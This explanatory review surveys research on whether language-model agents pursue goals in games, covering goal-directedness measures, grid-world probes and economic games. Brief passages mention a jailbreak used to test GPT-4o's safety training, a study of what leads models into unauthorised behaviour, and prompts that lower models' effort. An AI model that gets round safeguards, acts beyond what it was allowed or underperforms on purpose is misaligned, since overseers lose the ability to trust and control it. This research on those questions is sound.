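# Language-model agents in competitive and cooperative games: how far they pursue a goal without detailed instructions

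## What counts as pursuing a goal in a game

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text. A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives a description of a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. In recent years researchers have had such agents play rock-paper-scissors, card games with betting, bargaining games, Minecraft and many other games. Games are convenient because the rules fix what each action does and how the score is calculated, so experimenters can count results instead of judging them. Many of the experiments give the agent a high-level goal, which names the desired outcome, such as winning the most points, but not the steps that lead to it. How agents handle such goals also matters outside games, since people have begun to give them similarly open objectives, such as running a small shop at a profit.

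### One turn, from prompt to feedback

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *SmartPlay*, a set of six games for testing agents, had models play fifty rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a simple program. The program chose among the three options with fixed probabilities that the agent could not see. Each round went like this:

1. The software sends the model a short manual: the three options, which beats which, how many points each kind of win earns, and the goal, which is to maximise the score. It adds a record of the rounds so far and asks the model to think step by step about its next action.
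2. A follow-up request asks for one choice, copied exactly from the list of legal actions. The model answers, e.g., with rock.
3. The software compares the answer with the program's choice and reports the outcome in a sentence or two: the agent chose rock, the opponent chose scissors, the agent won and received so many points. That report joins the record, and the next round begins.

Artificial intelligence textbooks describe an agent as a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that interacts with an environment to achieve goals. *LUMINA* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, treats the language model as the policy.

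The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and carries out its actions. A game result always depends on both the model and the harness. In the rock-paper-scissors set-up, the model knows only what the harness shows it of earlier rounds. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for agents, points out that when the full record of a task is too long to fit in the model's context, the harness can keep the task going by summarising it. Harnesses also handle models' mistakes. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had models play newly generated card games. The harness sent each model the rulebook, the information it was entitled to see and a menu of legal actions. If a model sent a garbled reply that the harness could not repair, the harness played a random legal move, which happened in at most 0.33% of moves.

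### Four levels of instruction

Suppose the game stays the same and only the manual changes.

| Level | What the agent reads | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| No rules and no goal | It may press A, B or C; a message with a number follows each press | That it has an opponent, that the number is a score and higher is better, and everything in the rows below |
| A goal without rules | The same three buttons, and an instruction to collect as many points as possible | What beats what, what each win pays, and how the opponent plays |
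| Rules and a goal | The full rules, the points for each win, and the instruction to maximise the score | How the opponent plays, and how to profit from it |
| Rules, a goal and strategy advice | All of that, plus a tip: count the opponent's choices and pick the option with the best expected score | The counting and the arithmetic |

"Without detailed instructions" covers the first three rows of the table. Detailed instructions are guidance on how to reach the goal, such as subgoals, strategy advice or worked examples. In chess, advice to fight for the centre counts as a detailed instruction, but the rule that bishops move diagonally does not.

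Even with the rules in hand, a fair amount remains to discover. Write *p* for the probability of each choice by the opponent and *s* for the points that a win with each option earns. A loser scores the negative of the winner's points, so the expected score from playing paper is

*p*(rock) × *s*(paper) − *p*(scissors) × *s*(scissors).

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, and a win is worth one point and a loss minus one. On average, paper then earns 0.4 points a round, rock earns nothing and scissors loses 0.4. Nobody tells the agent that the opponent favors rock, so it has to notice this itself.

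Real experiments do not always fit in one row. In *SmartPlay*, the manual for the slot-machine game mentions two machines and the goal of earning the most, but not the odds. The manual for Messenger, a game about carrying a message past enemies, also advises the player to list the objects in view, match each with its description, and decide whether touching it is good or bad. The manual for Crafter, a survival game, even specifies which tool the player needs for which material, so a good score there is poor evidence of unaided planning. Comparing levels of instruction is more informative than testing any single level. *Reason to Play* (2026), a study of games whose rules players must discover by playing, recommends pairing such a game with a version that displays all the rules from the start. Any difficulty that remains in the second version comes from planning, since the player no longer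 has to discover the rules.

### Kinds of game, kinds of feedback

In a competitive game, one player's gain is another's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a cooperative game, the players succeed or fail together. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses a cooperative game in which two agents each propose a name from a list of ten and succeed when the names match. In a mixed-motive game, players gain from cooperating, but each can gain more by exploiting the others.

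The standard mixed-motive example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Bin Tareaf's version, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

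An agent can play the equilibrium and still pursue its goal poorly. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played the dilemma for a hundred rounds and were told to maximise their payoff. The game was not named, and the actions were labelled as two colours. Mutual defection, the equilibrium of a single round, earns each player one point. But in repeated play a player can respond to a defection in later rounds, and over ten rounds of Bin Tareaf's version two steady cooperators make 30 points each, while two steady defectors make 10. Game theorists argue that players who know which round is the last should defect in it, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the start. An agent that follows this argument against a partner who returns cooperation scores less than it could have by cooperating.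 Equilibrium play can also fall short in a competitive game such as rock-paper-scissors. With equal points, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, which earns zero on average against any opponent, even one who plays rock 60% of the time and could be beaten by playing paper more often.

Environmental feedback is what the agent learns from the consequences of its actions, including other players' moves. In rock-paper-scissors it is immediate, because points follow every choice. In tic-tac-toe the feedback that matters is delayed, because the player sees each reply on the board but learns only at the end whether the game was won. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, point out that this one result is too coarse to separate the strong moves in a game from the blunders. Delay also causes problems during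 the game. According to *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a model that reasons step by step tends to take whatever looks best at the current step, and these early commitments are hard to undo later. Its comparisons include GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they may not show how large the problem is today.

### Why a score is not enough

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". A weak player that does everything it can is therefore fully goal-directed even if it loses, and a strong player can win without trying hard. The paper turns this definition into a formula that compares an agent's result with what its separately measured skills would allow. A game score alone doesn't include this comparison, and a bad score has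 at least five possible explanations.

Lack of skill is the simplest explanation for why an agent loses a game. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four against a search program that tries out thousands of random continuations before each move. Each model lost all ten of its games, after 10.3 moves of its own on average, when perfect play would have lasted at least twenty. The same models beat a random player every time, and the researchers had set their reasoning effort to high, so they probably lost because they lacked skill. Skill varies a lot with the game, though. These models played Nim, a simple game, perfectly, and in *GENSTRAT* frontier models were competitive with exact equilibrium play on 27 card games that the researchers could solve.

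An agent may also act sensibly on a wrong picture of the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, move across a grid to a goal square. They then trained a second, much smaller network to decode a map from the model's internal activity, showing where the model placed itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so many of the wrong moves seem to have been sensible given the model's mistaken picture of the grid. The figure is rough because the decoding got only about 70 to 75% of the squares right, and it comes from one model.

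An agent may also misread the goal. Suppose that, against the earlier opponent who plays rock 60% of the time, a win with rock is worth 4 points and any other win is worth 1. Paper still wins most rounds and averages 0.4 points a round, but rock averages 0.6 despite winning only a fifth of the rounds. An agent that takes "maximise your score" to mean "win as often as possible" will play paper every round, and its misreading will look like a slight lack of skill.

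Agents can also give up early. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks whose workings the agent has to infer, manually classifies 47 failed Gemini 3 Pro Preview runs. In 38 of them the agent explored too little and settled for a poor strategy, and in 27 it lost track of evidence it had already gathered (a run could show both). It is hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it stopped exploring because it could not think of anything else to try or because it did not bother.

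Finally, training may make an agent hold back. Everitt and colleagues note that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and may also train them to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with a task that rewards patience. In mixed-motive games, the effect can look like generosity. In Bin Tareaf's ten-round dilemma, two small models, Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B, cooperated in every round when given a neutral description of their character. They never cooperated when the description was self-interested, although the payoffs were the same. Both models were therefore able to defect, even though they didn't do so under the neutral description.

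A good score can also mislead, most often because the agent has seen the game before. Wu and colleagues found in 2023 that models could recite the solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, from the starting position, but most got lost after a few moves. Newer models do better. Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe as a contest in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. (The numbers fit on a three-by-three grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all sum to 15, so it is the same game.) Models played largely as well as before, but the disguise was weak, since three of the cheaper models named tic-tac-toe in over nine-tenths of their reasoning summaries. When Rada and Lisý added 5 to every number, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only a quarter of its summaries and still chose an optimal move 99%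 of the time. GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88% to 79%. Recall explains part of the performance of some models, but it cannot explain all of it.

Changing a game's payoffs is a harder test than changing its wording, because a strategy remembered from the standard game then stops working. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Refusal normally leaves both with nothing, and people tend to refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the game so that the responder got 40 points for refusing. Of twelve models, only one refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff similar to the one people use in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, down to 10 points. Bin Tareaf also altered the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was always the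 better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds, which would look like good strategy in the ordinary dilemma. These results may well not carry over to frontier systems, because they come from one author's work on small open models, and the model that got the ultimatum game right was the only one trained for reasoning.

Shadarevian and colleagues rule out memorised solutions by generating games that no model is likely to have seen. Models can still use general strategic knowledge from other games, which the researchers want to measure anyway. Across 50 such games and about 40,000 matches, GPT-6 Astra, which they added in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at 0.72 chips a game above the average of the twelve models. Its lead over the next three is within the margin of error.

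Some scores depend more on how the game is presented than on the model playing it. When the same two actions were listed in the opposite order, the cooperation rate of Qwen3-14B, one of the models Bin Tareaf tested, fell by 58 percentage points. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that describing the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs in different words changes both how often models cooperate and what they earn.

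### What to ask of the evidence

Does the agent identify the goal? An experimenter can change what pays and see whether the behaviour follows.

One sign that an agent is pursuing a goal is that it forms subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help it reach the main goal. Fetching a useful object is stronger evidence of this if the agent leaves the object alone when it is useless. In Arghal and colleagues' grid, the agent fetched the key in all 100 runs when a locked door blocked the way. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves led towards the key. They suspect the agent learned this habit from games, where keys usually mean progress.

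One sign that an agent is pursuing a goal is that it revises its plans in response to feedback. In Crafter, the manual omits that a crafting table takes more than one piece of wood. GPT-4 tried with one, failed, and came back with two. In 13 of the 47 failed *OdysseyArena* runs, however, the agent kept repeating an invalid action after the environment had rejected it.

An agent that is pursuing a goal should persist after a setback. Everitt and colleagues test this with a tower of blocks that collapses partway through construction, after which the agent may rebuild or stop.

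Another question is whether the agent stays within what the person who set the goal would accept. The example given is making money, which is good, "but not by fraud". An agent told only to maximise its earnings has to supply that limit itself.

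## Tests that separate ability from effort

An agent that loses a game because it lacks skill needs a better model, but one that loses because it stops trying may need only a different prompt. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to estimate what the agent could have done and compare that with what it did.

### Actual score against possible score

Everitt and colleagues use three average scores on the same task. *R*(agent) is what the agent really achieves, *R*(random) is what random moves achieve, and *R*(full) is what the agent would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Goal-directedness is then

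(*R*(agent) − *R*(random)) / (*R*(full) − *R*(random)).

Suppose the task is to stack two blocks as high as possible. An agent would build 15 cm on average by choosing blocks at random and 18 cm by using its abilities fully. If it builds 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or two thirds. If another agent is worse at measuring blocks and could build 17 cm at best, building 17 cm gives it a goal-directedness of 1. A value of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and a value above 1 means the experimenters underestimated its abilities.

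Nobody can observe *R*(full) directly, so the researchers simulate it. Their blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. The agent may measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading contains a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. In a separate subtask, the agent only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record the error in its estimate. To simulate the tower task, they add one of these recorded errors to each block's true height, pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and calculate the true height of a tower built from them. *R*(full) is the average height over 10,000 simulations. An agent that measures badly even when it has nothing else to do therefore has a lower *R*(full) to reach.

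### What eight models did with the blocks

The researchers built four larger tasks out of five such abilities.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the lower tower is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
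| Plan and execute | The same, but also build the towers move by move | Those three, and building a prescribed arrangement |
| Combined | The same again, but measure the blocks first | All five |

In the two tasks that involve building towers from a plan, random moves replace a fifth of the agent's moves, and a fifth of the replies it gets contain an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each. It wrote in its reasoning that it should probably take several measurements,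 but it did not, and it built a poor pair of towers. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 cm, differed by far less than the typical error of about 1 cm, so they could not reliably show which block was taller.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Neither solved the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but both built about as well in it as when building was the only job. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost flawlessly in isolation but did no better than the others on the plan-and-execute task. A ranking by results alone would not show this difference.

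The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. That order also roughly matched how high each model built when its tower collapsed partway through, except for the Gemini models. The researchers take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. Eight models in a single world of blocks are weak evidence for that, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

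### Does the shortfall come from lack of effort?

The method assumes that a small task takes less effort than a large one. If a model also makes less than its full effort on the subtasks, *R*(full) comes out too low and the model looks more goal-directed than it is. The method also assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right overall plan, but in the tasks with two towers they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best one.

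A long conversation could also degrade a model's performance. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the work themselves, so length doesn't explain most of the gap. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

Another possibility is that combining skills is a separate skill. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that agents which get most individual steps right often fail the task as a whole. Some of this is because errors compound. An agent that gets each of ten necessary steps right 95% of the time completes all ten only about 60% of the time. The block simulation accounts for this by drawing an error for every subtask, but it doesn't account for the skill of noticing, mid-task, that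 a measurement is too rough to build on. When the researchers asked for the heights one at a time, they made part of that decision for the model, so a model that lacks this skill would look unmotivated in the results.

If lack of effort were the whole problem, encouragement should help a lot. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the information-gathering task, and its results improved but stayed far below what full use of its abilities would have given. Telling it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", made the results worse. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry on a much wider range of tasks, from programming to creative writing. The study added short motivating or demotivating statements before the task for five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Statements that the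 task was meaningless or hopeless reliably shortened the answers and lowered their quality, as rated by another language model. Promises and threats, such as a $1,000 reward for success, improved the work of some models and not others.

These prompts test motivation less cleanly than they seem to. One of the discouraging statements included "there is no point in trying hard", which a model might well treat as an instruction. A model that tried less in response would still be doing what the user asked. If encouragement barely helps, that may be because the model cannot identify what trying harder would involve.

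Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on the block tasks. They left them out because the models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The scores describe the models of early 2025, and as of October 2026 there seems to be no published rerun with later models, so it is unclear how newer ones would do.

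Work on search agents from 2026 suggests that agents now sometimes check too much, as well as too little. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching through documents, describes runs in which the agent kept searching after it had found everything it needed. In another run, the agent stopped after 13 queries without answering, having spent its last queries looking for a ready-made total instead of using the evidence it had. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes agents that used up all their turns confirming an answer they could already have given. The researchers pressed the agent to answer once it had used 70% of its turns and confirmed at least two facts. The block test places no limit or penalty on measurements, so excessive checking would not lower an agent's score there, but it would in a game with a limited number of moves.

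### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal and colleagues approached the same problem differently in experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, which could see the whole grid. They used a search algorithm to find every shortest path to the goal, and therefore the best moves at each step. The share of the model's moves that were among the best fell from 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% on grids without inner walls to 67% in mazes.

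Those figures alone could reflect ability, so the researchers also made changes that should not affect an agent pursuing only the goal. The model did about equally well when they mirrored the grids, rotated them, or swapped the start with the goal, but adding a useless key did affect its behavior. In the grid with no door, the model took the key in 17% of runs. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, while an agent indifferent to the key would do so about half the time.

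The two figures mean different things because going for the key worked against the goal on the grid without a door but did no harm on the grid with two routes. On the second grid, the preference for the key shows only that something besides the goal influenced the choice. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about a hundred pairs of runs, a gap of four points could easily be chance.

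Many of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the researchers decoded from its internal activity. This was true of up to 88% of wrong moves on grids with few walls, but only 37% in mazes, where the model did worst. Part of the reason may be that the probes (the networks that decoded the map) placed the model and the goal to within about two squares but were much worse at finding walls.

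The probes identified about 75% of the squares correctly before the model reasoned, but only 60% afterwards. Over the same interval, a probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The researchers interpret this as reasoning shifting the model's activity from representing the surroundings towards the immediate decision.

Even if a probe can read a map from the model's activity, the model may not use that map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues ran the model on a grid with the goal or the model's own position changed, then copied its activity into a run on the original grid. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once always did.

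The follow-up by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, splits a decision of the same model into three parts: where the model believes it is, which positions it seems to value, and which move it makes. The researchers infer the values from the model's past moves. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best move given its decoded beliefs. The gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. Reasoning thus seems to have helped the model act on its beliefs, even though its decoded position became less precise. These numbers deserve some caution because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, while guessing among four directions would get 25%.

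In three of the failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same "knowing-doing gap" in games with other players, where models can predict an opponent's next move and then fail to adapt their own play to it. A test that asks a model to predict its opponent's next move would therefore credit it with an ability that it may not be able to use while playing, and its poor play would then look like a lack of effort.

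The only evidence here from a more recent frontier model is informal. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid until the agent came near, GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning was almost entirely about its current position and rarely about its past moves. The researchers suspect that models get little training on problems of this kind, which would make this a failure of ability.

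### Working backwards from behaviour to a goal

Both approaches above start from a goal that the experimenter has set, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the agent's behaviour. It assumes that the agent is trying to maximise some utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers, and measures how well this assumption predicts what the agent does.

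Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Assume that the mouse wants cheese. For every possible rate of success, take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse.
2. Choose the version that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is the one that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
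3. Take the average natural logarithm of the probability that this version gives to the mouse's actual choices: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the same figure for a coin toss, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because the measure captures how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

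This calculation doesn't account for ability. Suppose the mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 80% of the time. Everitt and colleagues' formula rates the mouse as fully goal-directed, since it couldn't do any better. MacDermott and colleagues' measure still gives it a score of 0.19. The second measure is therefore a poor guide to effort, but it can help when an agent has misread its goal.

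The earlier rock-paper-scissors agent, for example, plays paper every round against an opponent who favours rock, although a win with rock earns four times as many points. If we assume that its goal is to win as often as possible, paper is the only sensible choice, so the assumption predicts every move and the score is ln 3, or 1.10. If we assume that its goal is to earn points, rock would be better, and even the best-fitting version of this assumption gives paper a probability of only about 44%, for a score of 0.27. The agent's moves alone suggest that it is playing for wins rather than points.

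The result depends on which goals the experimenter thinks to compare. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any agent that never varies its behaviour counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model against the text it produces. An agent may also look aimless because nobody has thought of the goal it is pursuing. The method also requires trying out other ways of behaving in the same environment, which may take too much computation in large environments. The published experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares and did not include language models.

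### Vague goals and second players

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. One can always add a condition to a goal and get a narrower one that fits the same behaviour. In their view, such a measure describes how well an experimenter's model fits the system, and a different model could fit it equally well.

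In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, enlarging the area that counted as the goal lowered the best possible agent's score for that goal, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. The same agent still scored high for a narrower goal that included only the nearest squares, and its behaviour could not rule out that this was its real goal.

But an experimenter can rule it out by changing the environment. If the nearest squares are blocked, an agent trying to reach any goal square will head for another one. The useless key likewise separates an agent trying to collect keys from one trying to reach the goal. Such tests can distinguish between two named goals, but no finite number of them will separate all the goals one could invent. Games with a stated score leave far fewer plausible goals, though some doubt remains, for example about whose payoff the agent is trying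 to raise.

Changing the environment can also reveal influences unrelated to any goal. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied six strategic and six non-strategic features of the situation for 23 models to see what led them into unauthorised behaviour. The two groups of features explained the behaviour about equally well. The researchers did not find that strategic features mattered more in more capable models.

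Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the model doesn't settle the issue either, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a second program could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This counts against a general-purpose goal detector, but it is a weaker objection to the grid-world probes, which read a single model's activity as it runs and don't have to work on any other model.

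They grant that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle agents whose limits keep them from reaching a goal. They are also open to the argument that such measures are useful in practice, as long as researchers state their assumptions and stick to suitable settings. They prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic multi-agent simulations, but admit that this has a problem too, since people may use agents quite differently in a few years.

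Their objection about other players matters most for games. If two mice race for the cheese in the grid, the best move for each depends on what the other does. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to guess which. Game theory can handle this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

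One reply is to keep the opponent's strategy fixed. The calculation for rock-paper-scissors works because the opponent is a program with set probabilities, which makes it part of the environment. However, the score then holds only for that opponent. Small games can also be solved exactly, as Shadarevian and colleagues did with 27 card games.

In Bin Tareaf's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that could play any strategy might cooperate in every round. If its partner starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move, the agent earns 30 points. Random play would earn 24.25 on average, and the best possible play, cooperating nine times and then defecting, would earn 32, so the goal-directedness formula gives 0.74. If the partner always defects, the agent earns nothing, while random play earns 5 points on average and the best play earns 10. The formula then gives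 −1, even though the agent behaved the same way in both games. Measuring effort in a mixed-motive game therefore requires pairing the agent with several kinds of partner and reporting the score for each.

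## Economic games played from the rules and an objective

In the block tasks, a taller tower was always better, but in a game with several players, doing well can mean earning a lot, helping the group earn a lot, or finishing ahead of everyone else. Behavioural economists use short games, with rules that fit in a paragraph, to see which of these goals people pursue. Researchers now give the same games to language-model agents, usually with the rules and one sentence about the objective, and sometimes with the rules alone.

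### What "do well" means with 20 tokens

In a public goods game, each player secretly chooses how many tokens to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Players keep whatever they held back. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SELFGOAL*, a study of agents that write their own subgoals, use a version with five players and a pot that doubles. Suppose each player has 20 tokens. A player who contributes *c* tokens, when all five together contribute *C*, ends up with

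20 − *c* + 2*C*/5.

Each player gets 40 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other four contribute everything, that player gets 20 + 160/5 = 52 tokens and the others get 32 each.

Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that player and 0.4 to each of the other four, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group makes a net gain of 1. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is therefore to contribute nothing, even though everyone would earn twice as much if all players contributed all their tokens.

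| Outcome | The agent gets | The group gets | The agent's lead over each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five contribute 20 | 40 | 200 | 0 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the agent holds back | 52 | 180 | 20 |
| Only the agent contributes | 8 | 120 | −20 |

An agent maximizing its own payoff does best when it alone holds back, and does better when everyone contributes than when nobody does. An agent maximizing the group's payoff does best when everyone contributes. An agent trying to beat the others also does best when it alone holds back, but it does equally well whether everyone or nobody contributes, because both are ties.

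In a single round, an agent maximizing its tokens and an agent trying to win both contribute nothing, so an observer can't tell them apart. Over several rounds, their behavior can differ. If the other players match whatever the agent gave in the previous round, an agent maximizing its tokens should contribute, since 40 tokens a round is better than 20. An agent trying to win should still contribute nothing, because each token it gives puts it one token further behind each of the other players.

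### Guessing two thirds of the average

In another game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and one who expects them to pick 22 picks 15. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

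But 0 is a good choice only if the others also choose low numbers. Suppose four players choose 50 and the agent chooses 0. The average is 40 and the target is 26.7. The agent is 26.7 away and the others are 23.3 away, so the agent loses. If it chooses 30 instead, the average is 46, the target is 30.7, and it wins. When the other four choose 50, the agent wins with any whole number from 5 to 49 and loses with 0 to 4.

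Yang and colleagues score this game as 100 minus the average number chosen, as do Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*. In the example, the losing choice of 0 scores 100 and the winning choice of 30 scores 70. The score measures how close agents' choices are to the equilibrium, although their goal in the prompt is to come closest to the target.

### GAMA-Bench

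Huang and colleagues combined the two games with six others into the benchmark GAMA-Bench. Ten copies of one model play each other, and the researchers run every game five times. Games in which everyone moves at once last 20 rounds. The prompt contains the rules, the results of earlier rounds and an objective, which in the public goods game is "to maximize your total token count by the end of the game".

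The researchers tested thirteen models, all released before 2025. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average score across the eight games, at 69.8 out of 100, followed by GPT-4o with 66.7 and Llama 3.1 70B with 65.9. The three versions of GPT-3.5 scored between 42 and 46.

These averages are weak evidence of how well the models pursued their objectives. In the guessing game, the agents learn the target after every round. If they all start at 50 and then copy the last target, their guesses go 50, 33, 22, 15 and so on, and they score about 92 over 20 rounds without considering the other players. GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.6, GPT-4o 94.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 95.4.

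The auction has a worse problem, because its score rewards low bids even when they lose. Each agent has a private value for an item, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The score is the percentage by which bids fall short of values, so an agent that always bids nothing scores 100 but almost never wins. If the values are evenly spread, in equilibrium each of ten bidders bids nine tenths of its value, which scores only 10.

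In the public goods game, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored a perfect 100 in all five runs, meaning no agent contributed a token. Each agent made 20 tokens a round. If all ten had contributed everything, each would have made 40. Perhaps each agent was maximising its own tokens and expected the others to give nothing regardless of what it did. The score doesn't establish this, because an agent that never considered the others would have scored the same.

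In the diner's dilemma, ten people split a restaurant bill equally. The costly dish is worth 20 to the diner and costs 20, and the cheap one is worth 15 and costs 10. Each diner gains 5 if everyone orders the cheap dish and nothing if everyone orders the costly one. But switching from the cheap dish to the costly one adds only 1 to a diner's share of the bill and 5 to their enjoyment, so a diner who cares only about personal gain orders the costly dish. The score is the percentage of costly orders.

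An agent that maximises its own payoff should keep its tokens in the public goods game and order the costly dish in the diner's dilemma. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.2 in the first game and 0.9 in the second, and Qwen2 72B scored 81.3 and 0.0. Both models gave little to the pot, but they almost never ordered the costly dish. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to caution. GPT-4o, for instance, reasoned that it would lose nothing if it contributed nothing. Caution fits both scores better than selfishness does, because a cautious agent keeps its tokens and also orders the cheap dish. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, since its instruction to maximise "overall satisfaction, balancing the quality of the dish and the cost shared" could easily be read as a request for restraint.

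The researchers also used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, to check whether that training was making GPT-4o play less selfishly. GPT-4o's score fell from 90.9 to 88.6 in the public goods game and from 10.7 to 7.5 in the diner's dilemma. Both changes are towards cooperation and small compared with the variation between runs. The results therefore give no evidence that training had suppressed more selfish play, though the jailbreak may not have worked very well.

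Feedback changed how GPT-3.5 played, but not always to its advantage. In the guessing game, its agents started at around 50 and chose lower numbers over the rounds. In the public goods game, when the researchers added a player who never contributed, the nine GPT-3.5 agents raised their contributions and made up for the shortfall. This helped the group, but each agent's objective was to maximise its own tokens.

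### Holding a grudge and taking turns

It is easier to calculate what an agent should have done when a game has only two players and two options. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play 144 such games, each for ten rounds. The options had neutral names, F and J, and the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had chosen what was best for that model. GPT-4 did best overall, with 0.854. It scored 0.992 in games where both players want the same outcome and 0.871 in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, but only 0.798 in games where the players must agree on an option but prefer different ones.

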